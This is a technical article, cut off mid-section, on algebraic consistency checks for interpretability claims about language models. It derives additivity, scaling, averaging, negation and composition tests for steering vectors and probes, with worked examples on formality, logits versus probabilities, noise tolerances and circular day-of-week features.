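# Algebraic consistency checks on interpretability claims: additivity, scaling, averaging, negation and composition

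## What linear and causal claims about a model say

Interpretability research studies the internals of trained neural networks to explain what they compute and why they behave as they do. Many findings about language models take one of two forms. A linear claim holds that the model represents a concept, such as sentiment or truthfulness, as a direction in the space of its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. A causal claim holds that certain parts of the model bring about a certain behaviour. Both kinds of claim have arithmetic consequences. For example, if two concepts are directions whose effects add, then shifting the activations along both directions at once should change the output by the sum of the changes that each shift produces alone. Anyone with access to the model's internals can measure whether it does. A consistency check compares measured effects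 with an algebraic relation that the claim implies.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that the network has computed at a given layer and token position is the activation at that point. Two kinds of component do the work in each layer: attention heads, which bring in information from other token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the vector at each position separately. Neither replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so the activation after layer $\ell$ is a running sum,

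$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and the other terms are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer $k$ contribute. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as the shared channel through which the components exchange information. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the activation with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The result is that token's logit, a raw score, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

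*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated technical note, explains that adding a vector at one layer also changes what the later layers contribute. Those layers receive a different input, apply non-linear functions to it, and so write different vectors into the stream. Only the final step, from the last activation to the logits, is linear. The additive architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that effects will add, and whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

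### A direction for formal tone

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model has a direction for formal tone. (The case is hypothetical, but the procedure is the standard one.) The researcher writes pairs of messages with the same content, one formal and one casual, runs the model on all of them, and records the activation at one chosen layer, at the last token. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives the difference of means:

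$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{formal}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{casual}).$$

A direction $v$ is a vector in activation space that is supposed to represent a concept. It is called a steering vector when a researcher uses it to replace the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model runs. The multiplier $\alpha$ is the dose. If the concept is formality, a positive dose should make the text more formal and a negative dose should make it more casual. The researcher measures the effect with a readout. For an email that lacks only its closing, the readout could be the logit of "Regards" minus the logit of "Cheers", the probability of "Regards", or the formality score that a human or machine judge gives the finished email.

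How clean is $v$? Suppose that every activation is a sum of directions $a_i$, each weighted by the strength $z_i$ of one concept in the text. Then

$$v = \sum_i \left(\bar z_i^{\,\text{formal}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{casual}}\right) a_i ,$$

where the bars denote averages within each group. Formality is in there, and so is anything else that differs on average between the two piles of messages, such as length or politeness. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied when vectors of this kind work, using six models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Steering worked best where the gap between the two means was large relative to the scatter within each group, with a correlation of 0.76 between that ratio and the strength of the effect. In synthetic data, where they had planted the true direction themselves, the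 same ratio closely tracked how well the difference of means recovered it.

A researcher can also use the same labelled messages to train a probe, a simple classifier that tells formal from casual activations. The probe usually computes a dot product $w \cdot h$ and compares it with a threshold, and it leaves the model unchanged.

Both methods require someone to name the concept first, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second, small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each learned direction, together with its strength on a given input, is an SAE feature. A researcher might label a feature "formal tone" after finding that the texts on which it is strongest are mostly legal letters and diplomatic notes. The dictionary has to be large because a network can store more features than it has dimensions if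 it lets their directions overlap a little, which causes some interference between them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this superposition and demonstrated it in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models.

### Storing, reading and steering

All these tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that many concepts are stored as directions whose contributions add. Elhage and colleagues write the activation as $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the strengths of the features present and each $W_i$ is a fixed direction. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version of the hypothesis, which covers only some concepts, and substantial evidence against the strong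 version, which covers all of them. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out that researchers had been using "linear" in at least three senses. In the subspace sense, switching a concept always moves the vector along the same line, whatever the rest of the text. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can recover the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a suitable vector changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone. For formal tone, these correspond to three claims that are easy to confuse: the model stores formality as an additive part of its activations, a linear probe can recover formality from them, and adding the formality direction makes the text more formal in proportion to the amount added.

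Additive storage is the most fundamental of the three. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, reduced it to two properties. The first is composition as addition, where the vectors of features that are present together sum. The second is intensity as scaling, where a stronger feature has a longer vector in the same direction. Olah left open whether linear readability belongs in the definition, but thought that if the two properties failed, interpretability would be "back to the drawing board" on many basic questions.

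Knowing that a model stores a concept does not tell us how the concept can be read. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough to store and recover the features. If the decoder must be a set of linear probes, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly as $k^2$. They also show that the vector that stores a feature can differ from the vector that reads it. For example, suppose a model stores formality along $(1, 0)$ and politeness along $(1, 1)$. A text with formality $f$ and politeness $p$ then has the activation $(f+p,\ p)$, and the probe $(1, -1)$ returns exactly $f$. But adding this same vector to steer the model raises formality by two units and lowers politeness by one, because $(1,-1) = 2\,(1,0)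 - (1,1)$. A probe can therefore read one concept perfectly and still change another when used for steering.

Real models behave in much this way. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous family of directions from a statistically efficient probe to the plain difference of means. They compared which directions best detected truthfulness or sentiment and which steered best, holding fixed the disturbance that each caused on unrelated text. Across three models, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference of means than the best directions for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Sadeghi and Becker computed their probes from a formula, so probes trained in the usual way might behave somewhat differently. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) used trained probes and restricted them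 to directions with a large effect on later computation. This reduced median detection accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4% and improved steering substantially. So part of what an ordinary probe picks up predicts the concept but has little influence on what the model does. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which concepts are present in the activations but not aligned with the output, and steering with the difference of means has no effect.

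Successful steering does not imply that a representation is linear, either. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that steering can succeed without perfect linearity, as long as an added vector has a predictable effect at some point in the network. A formality vector that works is therefore weak evidence that the model builds its activations by adding formality to everything else. *Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends combining a probe with steering, which is a stronger test than either alone but still does not establish that the model stores the feature additively.

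Whether an effect is proportional to the dose also depends on what is measured. Park and colleagues prove that adding more of a concept's vector to the model's final activation raises the probability of the target word. They do not prove that the probability rises in proportion to the dose, and it can't, since it cannot exceed 1. At the final layer, the difference between two logits does change linearly with dose. If each dose adds 2 to the gap between "Regards" and "Cheers", and the gap starts at zero, the probability of "Regards" between those two words goes from 50% to 88% to 98%. At earlier layers, where steering usually takes place, there is no proof that even the logit difference changes linearly. Bhattarai and Alhanai follow common practice and define steerability as the slope of the best-fit line through logit difference against dose. The slope reasonably summarizes how strongly a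 vector acts, but one can fit a line to a curve, so a large slope does not show that the response is linear.

### Claims about parts

Causal claims are about components rather than directions. A typical one might be that three attention heads carry the tone of an email from its greeting to its closing. Such a set of components, with the connections between them, is called a circuit. The basic test of a circuit is ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's contribution to see what changes. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output, or its output on other text. The effect is the readout before the replacement minus the readout after it.

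Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if ablating it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit receives activations from a different input. Circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

Redundancy is one reason the effects of separate changes may not add up. Suppose ablating head A lowers the "Regards" readout by 0.2, ablating head B lowers it by 0.3, and ablating both lowers it by 2.0. The interaction term, which is the joint effect of two changes minus the sum of their separate effects, is then 1.5, three times that sum. When only one head is ablated, the other makes up for most of the loss. A researcher who tested them one at a time would have ranked both as unimportant, and a list with one importance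 score per component could not describe their joint effect.

### Why a test that can fail is worth having

A claim is falsifiable if some possible measurement would count against it. Much of the evidence in interpretability does not test claims in this way. A dozen well-chosen texts on which a feature is active will make the label "formal tone" look right, but they would probably make several other labels look right too. Barez and colleagues list hand-picked examples and missing baselines among the field's weaknesses, and cite recent calls for falsifiable, reproducible claims. Calling something a "direction" is already a testable claim. Elhage and colleagues observed that anyone who speaks of a gender direction in word vectors is implicitly making strong claims about how the network is organised.

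*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes such a test that needed only subtraction and some further runs of the model. The paper studied a model's ability to detect that someone had added a concept vector to its activations. A simple hypothesis was that detection depends on a single direction. If so, for any two concept vectors A and B, at most one of A − B and B − A can push the model towards detection, because they point in opposite directions. Both differences triggered detection for some of the 2,000 pairs tested, so the single-direction hypothesis was wrong.

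It matters that these checks take little effort, because researchers tend to rely on claims about directions in later work, and it is better to find a fault in a claim before anyone builds a monitor on it. No real measurement satisfies an equation exactly, so each check also needs a noise floor, which is the deviation that measurement error alone would produce if the claim were true. Only a deviation above that floor counts as a failure.

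Five checks follow from the claims above.

- Additivity: the effect of adding two directions together, or of ablating two parts together, should equal the sum of the separate effects.
- Scaling: doubling the dose of a steering vector should double its effect.
- Averaging: steering with the average of several vectors should produce the average of their effects.
- Negation: subtracting a direction should have the opposite effect to adding it, and of the same size.
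- Composition: the vector for a compound, such as a two-step task or a two-word phrase, should follow by a fixed rule from the vectors of its parts.

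## The five checks derived, and what a failure refutes

A single function is enough to state four of the five checks. Let $R(h)$ be the readout when the activation at the chosen layer is $h$, and let

$$f(v) = R(h+v) - R(h)$$

be the change in the readout when a researcher adds the vector $v$. In the email example, $v$ is the formality direction multiplied by its dose, and $f(v)$ is how far the gap between the logits of "Regards" and "Cheers" moves. Adding nothing changes nothing, so $f(0) = 0$. If the response is linear, the equations in the middle column hold for any vectors $a$, $b$ and $v$.

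| Check | Prediction | Left side minus right side, to second order |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity | $f(a+b) = f(a) + f(b)$ | $a^\top H b$ |
| Scaling | $f(2v) = 2f(v)$ | $v^\top H v$ |
| Negation | $f(v) + f(-v) = 0$ | $v^\top H v$ |
| Averaging | $f\left(\tfrac{a+b}{2}\right) = \tfrac{f(a)+f(b)}{2}$ | $-\tfrac18 (a-b)^\top H (a-b)$ |

The right-hand column gives the residual, the amount by which each prediction misses. It comes from approximating $f$ near zero by a slope and a curvature:

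$$f(v) \approx g^\top v + \tfrac12 v^\top H v .$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, the list of slopes of the readout along each coordinate of the activation. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), which records how the slope along one coordinate changes as the activation moves along another. For additivity, substituting $a+b$ gives

$$f(a+b) \approx g^\top a + g^\top b + \tfrac12 a^\top H a + \tfrac12 b^\top H b + a^\top H b .$$

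The first four terms are $f(a) + f(b)$, and the remaining term, $a^\top H b$, is the interaction term from the example of the two attention heads, now for added vectors. The other rows follow by the same substitution. Doubling $v$ doubles the slope term but quadruples the curvature term, so $f(2v) - 2f(v) = v^\top H v$. Reversing $v$ flips the sign of the slope term and leaves the curvature term unchanged, so $f(v) + f(-v) = v^\top H v$.

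The checks overlap, but none is redundant in practice. Suppose the readout depends on two coordinates as $f = x + y + xy$. Doubling either coordinate alone doubles its effect, but moving both by one unit changes $f$ by 3, while additivity predicts 2. With $f = x + x^2 + y + y^2$, the two effects add, but doubling either coordinate does not double its effect. If additivity held for every pair of vectors and $f$ were continuous, the other three equations would follow, but a researcher tests only some pairs.

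Unlike the other checks, composition uses an equation between vectors. In the simplest version, the vector for a compound should be the sum of the vectors for its parts, $v_{AB} = v_A + v_B$. If the two sides differ by $\delta$, the readout changes by about $g^\top\delta$, which depends on the slope $g$ and not on the curvature.

### Every smooth network passes at small doses

If every vector is multiplied by a dose $t$, the effects shrink in proportion to $t$ and the curvature residuals in proportion to $t^2$, so the residual as a share of the effect shrinks in proportion to $t$. For example, if a vector at dose 1 moves the readout by 2 logits and the additivity residual is 0.5, the residual is a quarter of the effect. At dose 0.1, the effect is about 0.2 logits and the residual is 0.005, a fortieth of the effect. Any network with smooth operations will therefore pass the four checks in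 the table at small enough doses, whatever its directions stand for, unless a vector has no slope term and its whole effect is curvature. Smaller doses don't make the composition check easier to pass, because its residual shrinks only as fast as the effect.

Some steering methods exploit this. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) uses small shifts in a model's activations to approximate the effect of retraining it, and recommends keeping the shifts small because the neglected terms grow with the square of the shift size. *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives a steering vector for each of several behaviours and sums them, which is valid when the Hessian is small enough. A small-dose check is the right one for methods like these because they use small doses.

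A pass generally counts only at the doses the claim concerns. If it takes a dose of 4 to make the emails noticeably formal, a pass at 0.5 is little evidence about the formality vector. Doubling a dose of 4 gives 8, which nobody may ever use, so comparing 2 with 4 is more relevant. An additivity check should use both vectors at their working doses, even though the sum lies farther from the starting point than either vector alone. On an activation plateau, a check can pass just because small pushes barely change the output.

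*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the Hessian for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with four behaviours and three layers per model, or 36 combinations in all. The readout was the negative log-probability of one target token, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, averaged over 12 prompts. The largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature along the most curved direction, was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest one estimated. Only about 1–5% of a typical steering vector's squared length lay in the 15 most curved directions. Removing that part hardly changed the vector's direction (the cosine between old and new stayed above 0.97), but it lowered the upper bound on the curvature along the vector by a median factor of four. Two vectors that look almost identical can therefore have quite different residuals, so a pass for one doesn't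 show that the other would pass.

The slope and the curvature also depend on the starting activation $h$, which varies with the prompt. *Curveball Steering* (2026) grouped the activations from a single dataset into clusters and computed a steering vector for each, and these vectors differed substantially from the vector for the whole dataset. Averaging over prompts before checking can therefore hide a failure. If the residual is +0.5 on half the prompts and −0.5 on the other half, the average effects add exactly, even though the claim is wrong on every prompt. It is safer to compute the residual for each prompt and look at the spread.

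### Logits and probabilities

Suppose the gap between the logits of "Regards" and "Cheers" starts at 0, two directions each add 2 to it, and both together add 4. Counting only these two words, the probability of "Regards" then rises along the same curve as it did for one vector at increasing doses.

| | Logit gap | Probability of "Regards" |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 0.50 |
| One vector | 2 | 0.88 |
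| Both vectors | 4 | 0.98 |
| Sum predicted from separate effects | 4 | 1.26 |

The two columns describe the same model, but the additivity check passes on logits and fails on probabilities. Each vector alone raises the probability by 0.38 from a baseline of 0.5, so additivity predicts an impossible probability of 1.26 when both are added. The observed joint effect is 0.28 less than the sum of the individual effects.

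The example also shows a limit of the second-order formulas. At a probability of 0.50, the curve from logits to probabilities is steepest and has no curvature, so $a^\top H b$ is zero and the formula predicts a pass. The whole shortfall comes from higher-order terms. The formulas describe how residuals begin to grow, but at large doses one has to measure the residuals directly. Starting at 0.50 also explains why the negation check passes here. A dose of −1 lowers the probability to 0.12, a change of −0.38, which exactly mirrors the change from a dose of +1. On a prompt where the gap starts at 2, the same vector raises the probability by 0.10 and its negative lowers it by 0.38, so the negation check fails badly.

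Azizi and colleagues prove a decomposition that separates the two places where curvature can arise. In slightly more general notation, let the readout be a function $\rho$ of the logits $z$, and let $J$ be the matrix of slopes of each logit with respect to each coordinate of the activation. Then

$$H = J^\top (\nabla^2 \rho)\, J \;+\; \sum_j \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial z_j}\, \nabla^2 z_j .$$

The first term is curvature in the readout itself, magnified by the later layers' effect on the vector. The second is curvature in the later layers. When the readout is a difference between two logits, $\nabla^2\rho$ is zero and only the second term remains. Azizi and colleagues state that the first term typically dominates in their setting, where the readout is a log-probability. If that is right, using a logit difference instead would remove much of the curvature they measured.

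Logits still aren't the correct readout for every purpose. Someone who wants to know how often a model will refuse a dangerous request cares about a probability. It makes sense then to add the effects in logits and convert the total to a probability, which in the example gives the right answer of 0.98. A judge's score from 1 to 5 is harder to handle because it has a ceiling, like a probability, but no known formula converts it to a scale on which effects should add. A researcher can't fairly run the check on several readouts and report only the one that passed.

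### Checks that cannot fail

Some equations look like consistency checks and hold whatever the model does. Suppose a researcher collects formal, neutral and casual texts, call them A, B and C, and computes the difference of means for each pair. Then

$$v_{A-C} = v_{A-B} + v_{B-C},$$

because $\bar h_A - \bar h_C = (\bar h_A - \bar h_B) + (\bar h_B - \bar h_C)$. The mean for B cancels. The equation would hold just as well if the activations were random numbers or if someone had shuffled the labels, so it is no evidence that formality lies along a line.

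There are two ways to turn it into a real test. One is to compute each difference from its own set of texts, so that the two vectors use different samples of B. Sampling error will then cause some mismatch, but any further mismatch means the contrast between neutral and casual depends on which texts the researcher chose. The other is to steer with the vectors and compare their effects. The equality $f(v_{A-C}) = f(v_{A-B}) + f(v_{B-C})$ depends on the later layers and can easily fail.

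The checks also pass trivially when the readout is linear by construction. If a researcher adds vectors at some layer and measures the result with a linear probe at that same layer, then $f(v) = w^\top v$ exactly, and all four checks pass by arithmetic. A sparse autoencoder's decoder is also a plain sum, but *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that later computation can make the effects of SAE features reinforce or suppress each other. Averaging becomes trivial when $a$ and $b$ are nearly the same vector, because the residual depends only on $a - b$. It helps to run each check on a case where the claim should be false, such as shuffled labels or random directions, because an equation that also holds there doesn't test the claim.

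### Setting a tolerance

The noise floor depends on how many measurements go into the residual. Written out in full, the additivity residual is

$$R(h+a+b) - R(h+a) - R(h+b) + R(h).$$

If each of the four readings has an independent standard error $s$, the standard error of the residual is $2s$. For doubling and negation, where one of the readings counts twice, it is about $2.4s$. For averaging it is about $1.2s$, because the baseline reading cancels. Averaging can still be less sensitive than doubling. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and equally long, and the curvature is the same in every direction, the averaging residual is a quarter of the doubling residual, while its noise is half as large. With the same number of prompts, averaging then has half the signal-to-noise ratio of doubling.

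Researchers normally use the same prompts in every condition, so the errors are rarely independent. It is then better to compute the residual for each prompt and take the standard error across prompts. A logit on a fixed prompt has almost no random error, so most of the uncertainty comes from which prompts were sampled. When the readout is a judge's score for generated text, random sampling of the text and inconsistent judging add to the uncertainty.

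Suppose two vectors each add 2 logits on average over 100 prompts, and together they add 3.75. The average residual is 3.75 − 4 = −0.25. If the residual varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, its standard error is 0.1, and if additivity were exact, the average would fall outside ±0.2 only about one time in twenty. The observed −0.25 is outside that range, so the deviation is above the noise floor and exact additivity is false.

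But almost nobody believes that effects in a neural network add exactly, and with enough prompts every claim of exact additivity will fail. A useful claim also needs a tolerance, the largest deviation acceptable for its purpose. With a tolerance of 10% of the predicted effect, or 0.4 logits, the result is undecided, because the likely range of the true residual, −0.45 to −0.05, extends beyond it. If the same average and spread held over 400 prompts, the range would narrow to between −0.35 and −0.15. The claim of additivity to within 10% would then pass, though exact additivity would still be false.

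A claim therefore passes a check only if the whole estimated range of the deviation lies within a tolerance set before the measurement. Failing to find a significant deviation is not enough, because a study with ten prompts and an erratic judge will never find one. Small doses make deviations even harder to detect, since the residual shrinks with the square of the dose while the measurement noise stays the same. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) includes a tolerance in its proposed definition, under which a claim of linear representation should name the model, the layer, the feature, the dataset and the largest acceptable error.

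### What a failure refutes

A check can fail for at least four reasons: the claim about how the model stores the concepts may be wrong, later layers may not respond linearly, the readout may be faulty, or the dose may be wrong. Some follow-up tests can distinguish these causes, and most need no new equipment.

The readout is the easiest to rule out. If the researcher saved the logits, recomputing the residual on them needs no new model runs, and if the failure vanishes, the original scale caused it. To test the dose, the researcher can halve both vectors and repeat the check. If curvature caused the failure, the residual should fall to about a quarter of its size. If it does, the effects still add at smaller doses, and only the claim at full strength has failed. If the residual only halves, curvature isn't the main cause, and the vectors themselves may be wrong, as when a composition rule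 fails.

Separating storage from the later layers takes more thought. Adding $a$ and $b$ to an activation is addition by construction, so the activation at that layer really is $h+a+b$. Whatever goes wrong afterwards goes wrong in the later layers or in the readout. A failed steering check therefore can't refute additive storage on its own. Storage is a claim about what happens when the model reads text, and the direct test uses text: collect messages that are formal and polite, formal only, polite only, and neither, and compute

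$$h_{\text{both}} - h_{\text{formal}} - h_{\text{polite}} + h_{\text{neither}}$$

from their average activations. Additive storage predicts zero, up to noise. If the model passes this test and fails the steering check, it stores formality and politeness additively but responds to them in combination. A model might, for instance, treat a message that is both very formal and very polite as a complaint.

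Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish formation (how a model builds a representation from the input) from use (whether later computation relies on it). They argue that much of the literature conflates the two. Their formal definition of formation requires only that some linear map recover the feature to within the tolerance, so it corresponds to what a probe can read and is weaker than additive storage.

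A failure can also mean that the researcher chose the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues cite a small model trained on the moves of Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc were only 62–75% accurate, which looked like evidence for a non-linear representation. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes instead distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose disc was on each square.

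This kind of rescue is legitimate when the new claim is specific and passes a new test, but it is risky because it is always available. The weak linear representation hypothesis covers only some concepts, so, as Lee and colleagues note, its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that the hypothesis doesn't cover that concept. The researchers recommend testing claims about one feature in one setting. A claim tested by a consistency check should also specify the readout and the range of doses, because otherwise its defenders can explain away a failure by changing either one.

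What a failed check refutes also depends on how strong the original claim was. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists several properties that people may mean by a linear direction. A weak one is that the concept correlates with the activation's position along the direction. A stronger one is that the concept's strength rises steadily with the length of the vector. Neither implies that doubling the dose doubles the effect. A failed doubling check therefore doesn't refute the claim that a larger dose makes emails more formal, but it does undermine predicting the effect of a dose of 8 from the effect at 4.

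### Days of the week

For some concepts the checks fail because a different algebra holds. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, in order, within a plane in activation space. They found similar circles for the months. If Monday is day 0, the position of day $k$ is

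$$c(k) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

A researcher who expected these vectors to behave like the formality vector would get strange results. The average of Monday and Wednesday points towards Tuesday but has only 62% of its length. The average of all seven days is zero. The negative of Monday points halfway between Thursday and Friday. No single steering vector works for "two days later", because the step from Monday to Wednesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Saturday. Computing one as a difference of means over all seven starting days would give exactly zero, because the steps cancel.

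Rotation does work. Let $Q$ be the rotation that turns the circle by a seventh of a full turn, so that $c(k+1) = Q\,c(k)$. Then "two days later" is $Q^2$. The rotations compose, so $Q^2Q^3 = Q^5$, and $Q^7$ leaves every day where it was. These predictions are as definite as additivity, and we can test them in the same way.

Engels and colleagues also tested the effect of changing a model's position on the circle. They used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 combinations of day and duration. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the corresponding 144 problems with months, they scored 125 and 143. The researchers then trained a probe to find the circle, moved the activation to the position of a different day, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively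 as replacing the entire activation with the one from a prompt about the other day. When they moved the activation to points throughout the circle's plane, at distances from the center of zero to twice the radius, Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

This is a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis if the hypothesis says that every concept has a single line. It isn't necessarily one if the hypothesis requires only addition and scaling, the two properties that Chris Olah proposed in research notes from Anthropic. Olah argued that a circle can satisfy both if each point keeps its meaning as it moves outward from the centre and changes in meaning correspond to changes in angle. Engels and colleagues accept this, and call their features linear in the sense that they occupy a flat plane. They also observed that the radius of the circle in GPT-2, an older and smaller model,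 behaves like an intensity. On this reading, a doubled Tuesday vector represents Tuesday more strongly, and the Tuesday vector can be added to the vectors for unrelated concepts. Lee and colleagues list a harder case, from an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. It encodes a token's position in concentric layers, so scaling the vector changes which position it represents.

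However, a circle on a plot does not show which algebra applies. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages from Wikipedia. Each month had its own feature, either present or absent. The learned directions for the months still formed a circle, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages and overlapping their directions saved space. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, whose strength records that something is there, from value-coding features, whose strength is itself the information. Doubling a presence-coding feature for December still represents December, only more strongly. But if a coordinate stores the cosine of an angle, scaling it changes what it means. Tuesday's cosine is about 0.62, and doubling it gives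 about 1.25, which isn't the cosine of any angle.

The experiments on Mistral establish that the model uses the plane, but separate day features with directions spread around a circle could also make the answer depend on the angle. Engels and colleagues' last experiment gives stronger evidence of a continuous quantity. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" landed between Monday and Tuesday, though a mixture of two day features might also produce this result.

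*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that a displacement between two activations, a probe that reads them and a plane that contains a circle follow different rules when the coordinates change. A researcher has to say which of these a claim is about before deriving an equation from it. For days of the week, a failure of negation or averaging refutes the claim that they lie on a line, but not the claim that they lie on a circle in a plane.

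### What a pass leaves open

If the formality vector passes all the checks at working doses, on logits and within a tight tolerance, then the readout responds linearly to the vector. The vector may still not be the model's representation of formality.

When the readout is one number and the response is linear, $f(v) = g^\top v$, so only the part of $v$ along $g$ affects the readout. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, 4,095 independent directions have no effect on it. For example, if $g = (1, 0)$, the vectors $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 5)$ point in very different directions, but both change the readout by 2 and pass additivity, scaling, averaging and negation. A researcher using only this readout on this prompt could not determine which of the two vectors the model uses.

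Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this for all the logits at once. A vector is identifiable if no other vector, apart from a rescaled copy, produces the same outputs on every prompt at every dose. To first order, adding $v$ at dose $\alpha$ changes the logits by $\alpha J v$, with $J$ the same matrix of slopes as before. If there is a vector $v_0$ with $Jv_0 = 0$, then

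$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv,$$

so $v + v_0$ has the same effect as $v$. Multiplying $v_0$ by any number gives another such vector, which makes infinitely many that nobody could distinguish by their effects.

The algebra is correct, but how much it proves about a real model depends on whether such a $v_0$ exists. A model with a 50,000-token vocabulary and 4,000-dimensional activations has enough logits for every direction to have some effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on the expectation that many directions have very little effect, which gives vectors that are only nearly equivalent. The matrix $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, and full equivalence needs a single $v_0$ that has no effect on any prompt. Measuring more prompts or outputs can shrink the set of candidates. The proof covers only the linear approximation, so two vectors that have the same effect at small doses might have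 different effects at larger ones.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on five traits, including formality. For each trait, they built a difference-of-means vector from 50 pairs of prompts, added a random perpendicular vector of length 1, and compared the resulting texts with and without the addition. Classifiers scored the traits on 100 new prompts. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. They count any difference under 0.2, the conventional limit for a negligible effect, as equivalence.

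This test is less demanding when the steering vectors are long, because adding a unit vector to a long one changes little. The threshold also matters. In a version of the study with three traits and simpler, word-based scoring, the differences across 24 combinations of model, trait and prompt type ranged from 0.21 to 0.63. All were above 0.2, though Venkatesh and Kurapath still describe most as small. In the same version, adding a perpendicular vector of matching length moved the logits 49% to 90% as far as replacing the steering vector with a random one, while the most likely next token stayed the same in 81–96% of cases. The perpendicular vectors therefore changed the logits considerably but the measured trait only slightly, which suggests that many vectors look equivalent partly because the readout is coarse.

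Weak steering could also explain some of the results. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, an abstract of the same work, reports that perpendicular perturbations were 95–100% as effective as the original steering. If a random direction makes text as formal as the formality vector does, perhaps neither did much, and only a comparison with unsteered text can rule that out. The same worry applies to another experiment, in which Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the difference of means with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. The two vectors had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet their effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If the component had a strong effect on sentiment, its negative should have the opposite effect, and the match with the difference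 of means would depend on which sign the software returned. Steering with both signs would have been an easy way to test whether the component had a strong effect.

These doubts don't affect the theoretical point, which for a single readout follows from the dot product alone. The abstract proposes extra assumptions that could single out one vector, including that the concepts are statistically independent, that few of them are active at once, and that the same vector works across different kinds of text and layers. In the three-trait version, Venkatesh and Kurapath found that varied prompts alone were not enough, and they did not test independence or sparsity.

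The most useful control is a set of random vectors of the same length as the formality vector, applied at the same strengths. If their effects also add, scale and reverse, the model responds linearly to vectors of that size in general, and passing the checks is no evidence that the formality vector represents formality.

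## Do the effects of two added directions sum?

Testing additivity takes four readings: with neither change ($R_0$), with change A alone ($R_A$), with change B alone ($R_B$) and with both ($R_{AB}$). Researchers call this a 2×2 design, because the four conditions fill a table with two rows and two columns. The interaction term is

$$I = R_{AB} - R_A - R_B + R_0 ,$$

and additivity predicts that it is zero, give or take the noise floor. Nobody can compute it without all four readings. That may sound too obvious to mention, but several published experiments with pairs of steering vectors lack one of them.

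The two changes can be pieces of text, to test whether the model stores two things additively, or steering vectors, to test whether its later layers respond additively.

### A persona and a task in the same prompt

A prompt such as "As Warren Buffett, recommend a book" combines a persona with a task. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested whether models combine the two by addition. For each pair, Xu ran four prompts: persona and task, persona only, task only, and a baseline with a stock persona ("a thoughtful person") and a stock task (advising someone who faces a difficult decision). Subtracting the baseline activation from the other three gives the joint effect $\Delta_{XY}$, the persona effect $\Delta_X$ and the task effect $\Delta_Y$. The interaction term is the vector $\Delta_{XY} - \Delta_X - \Delta_Y$.

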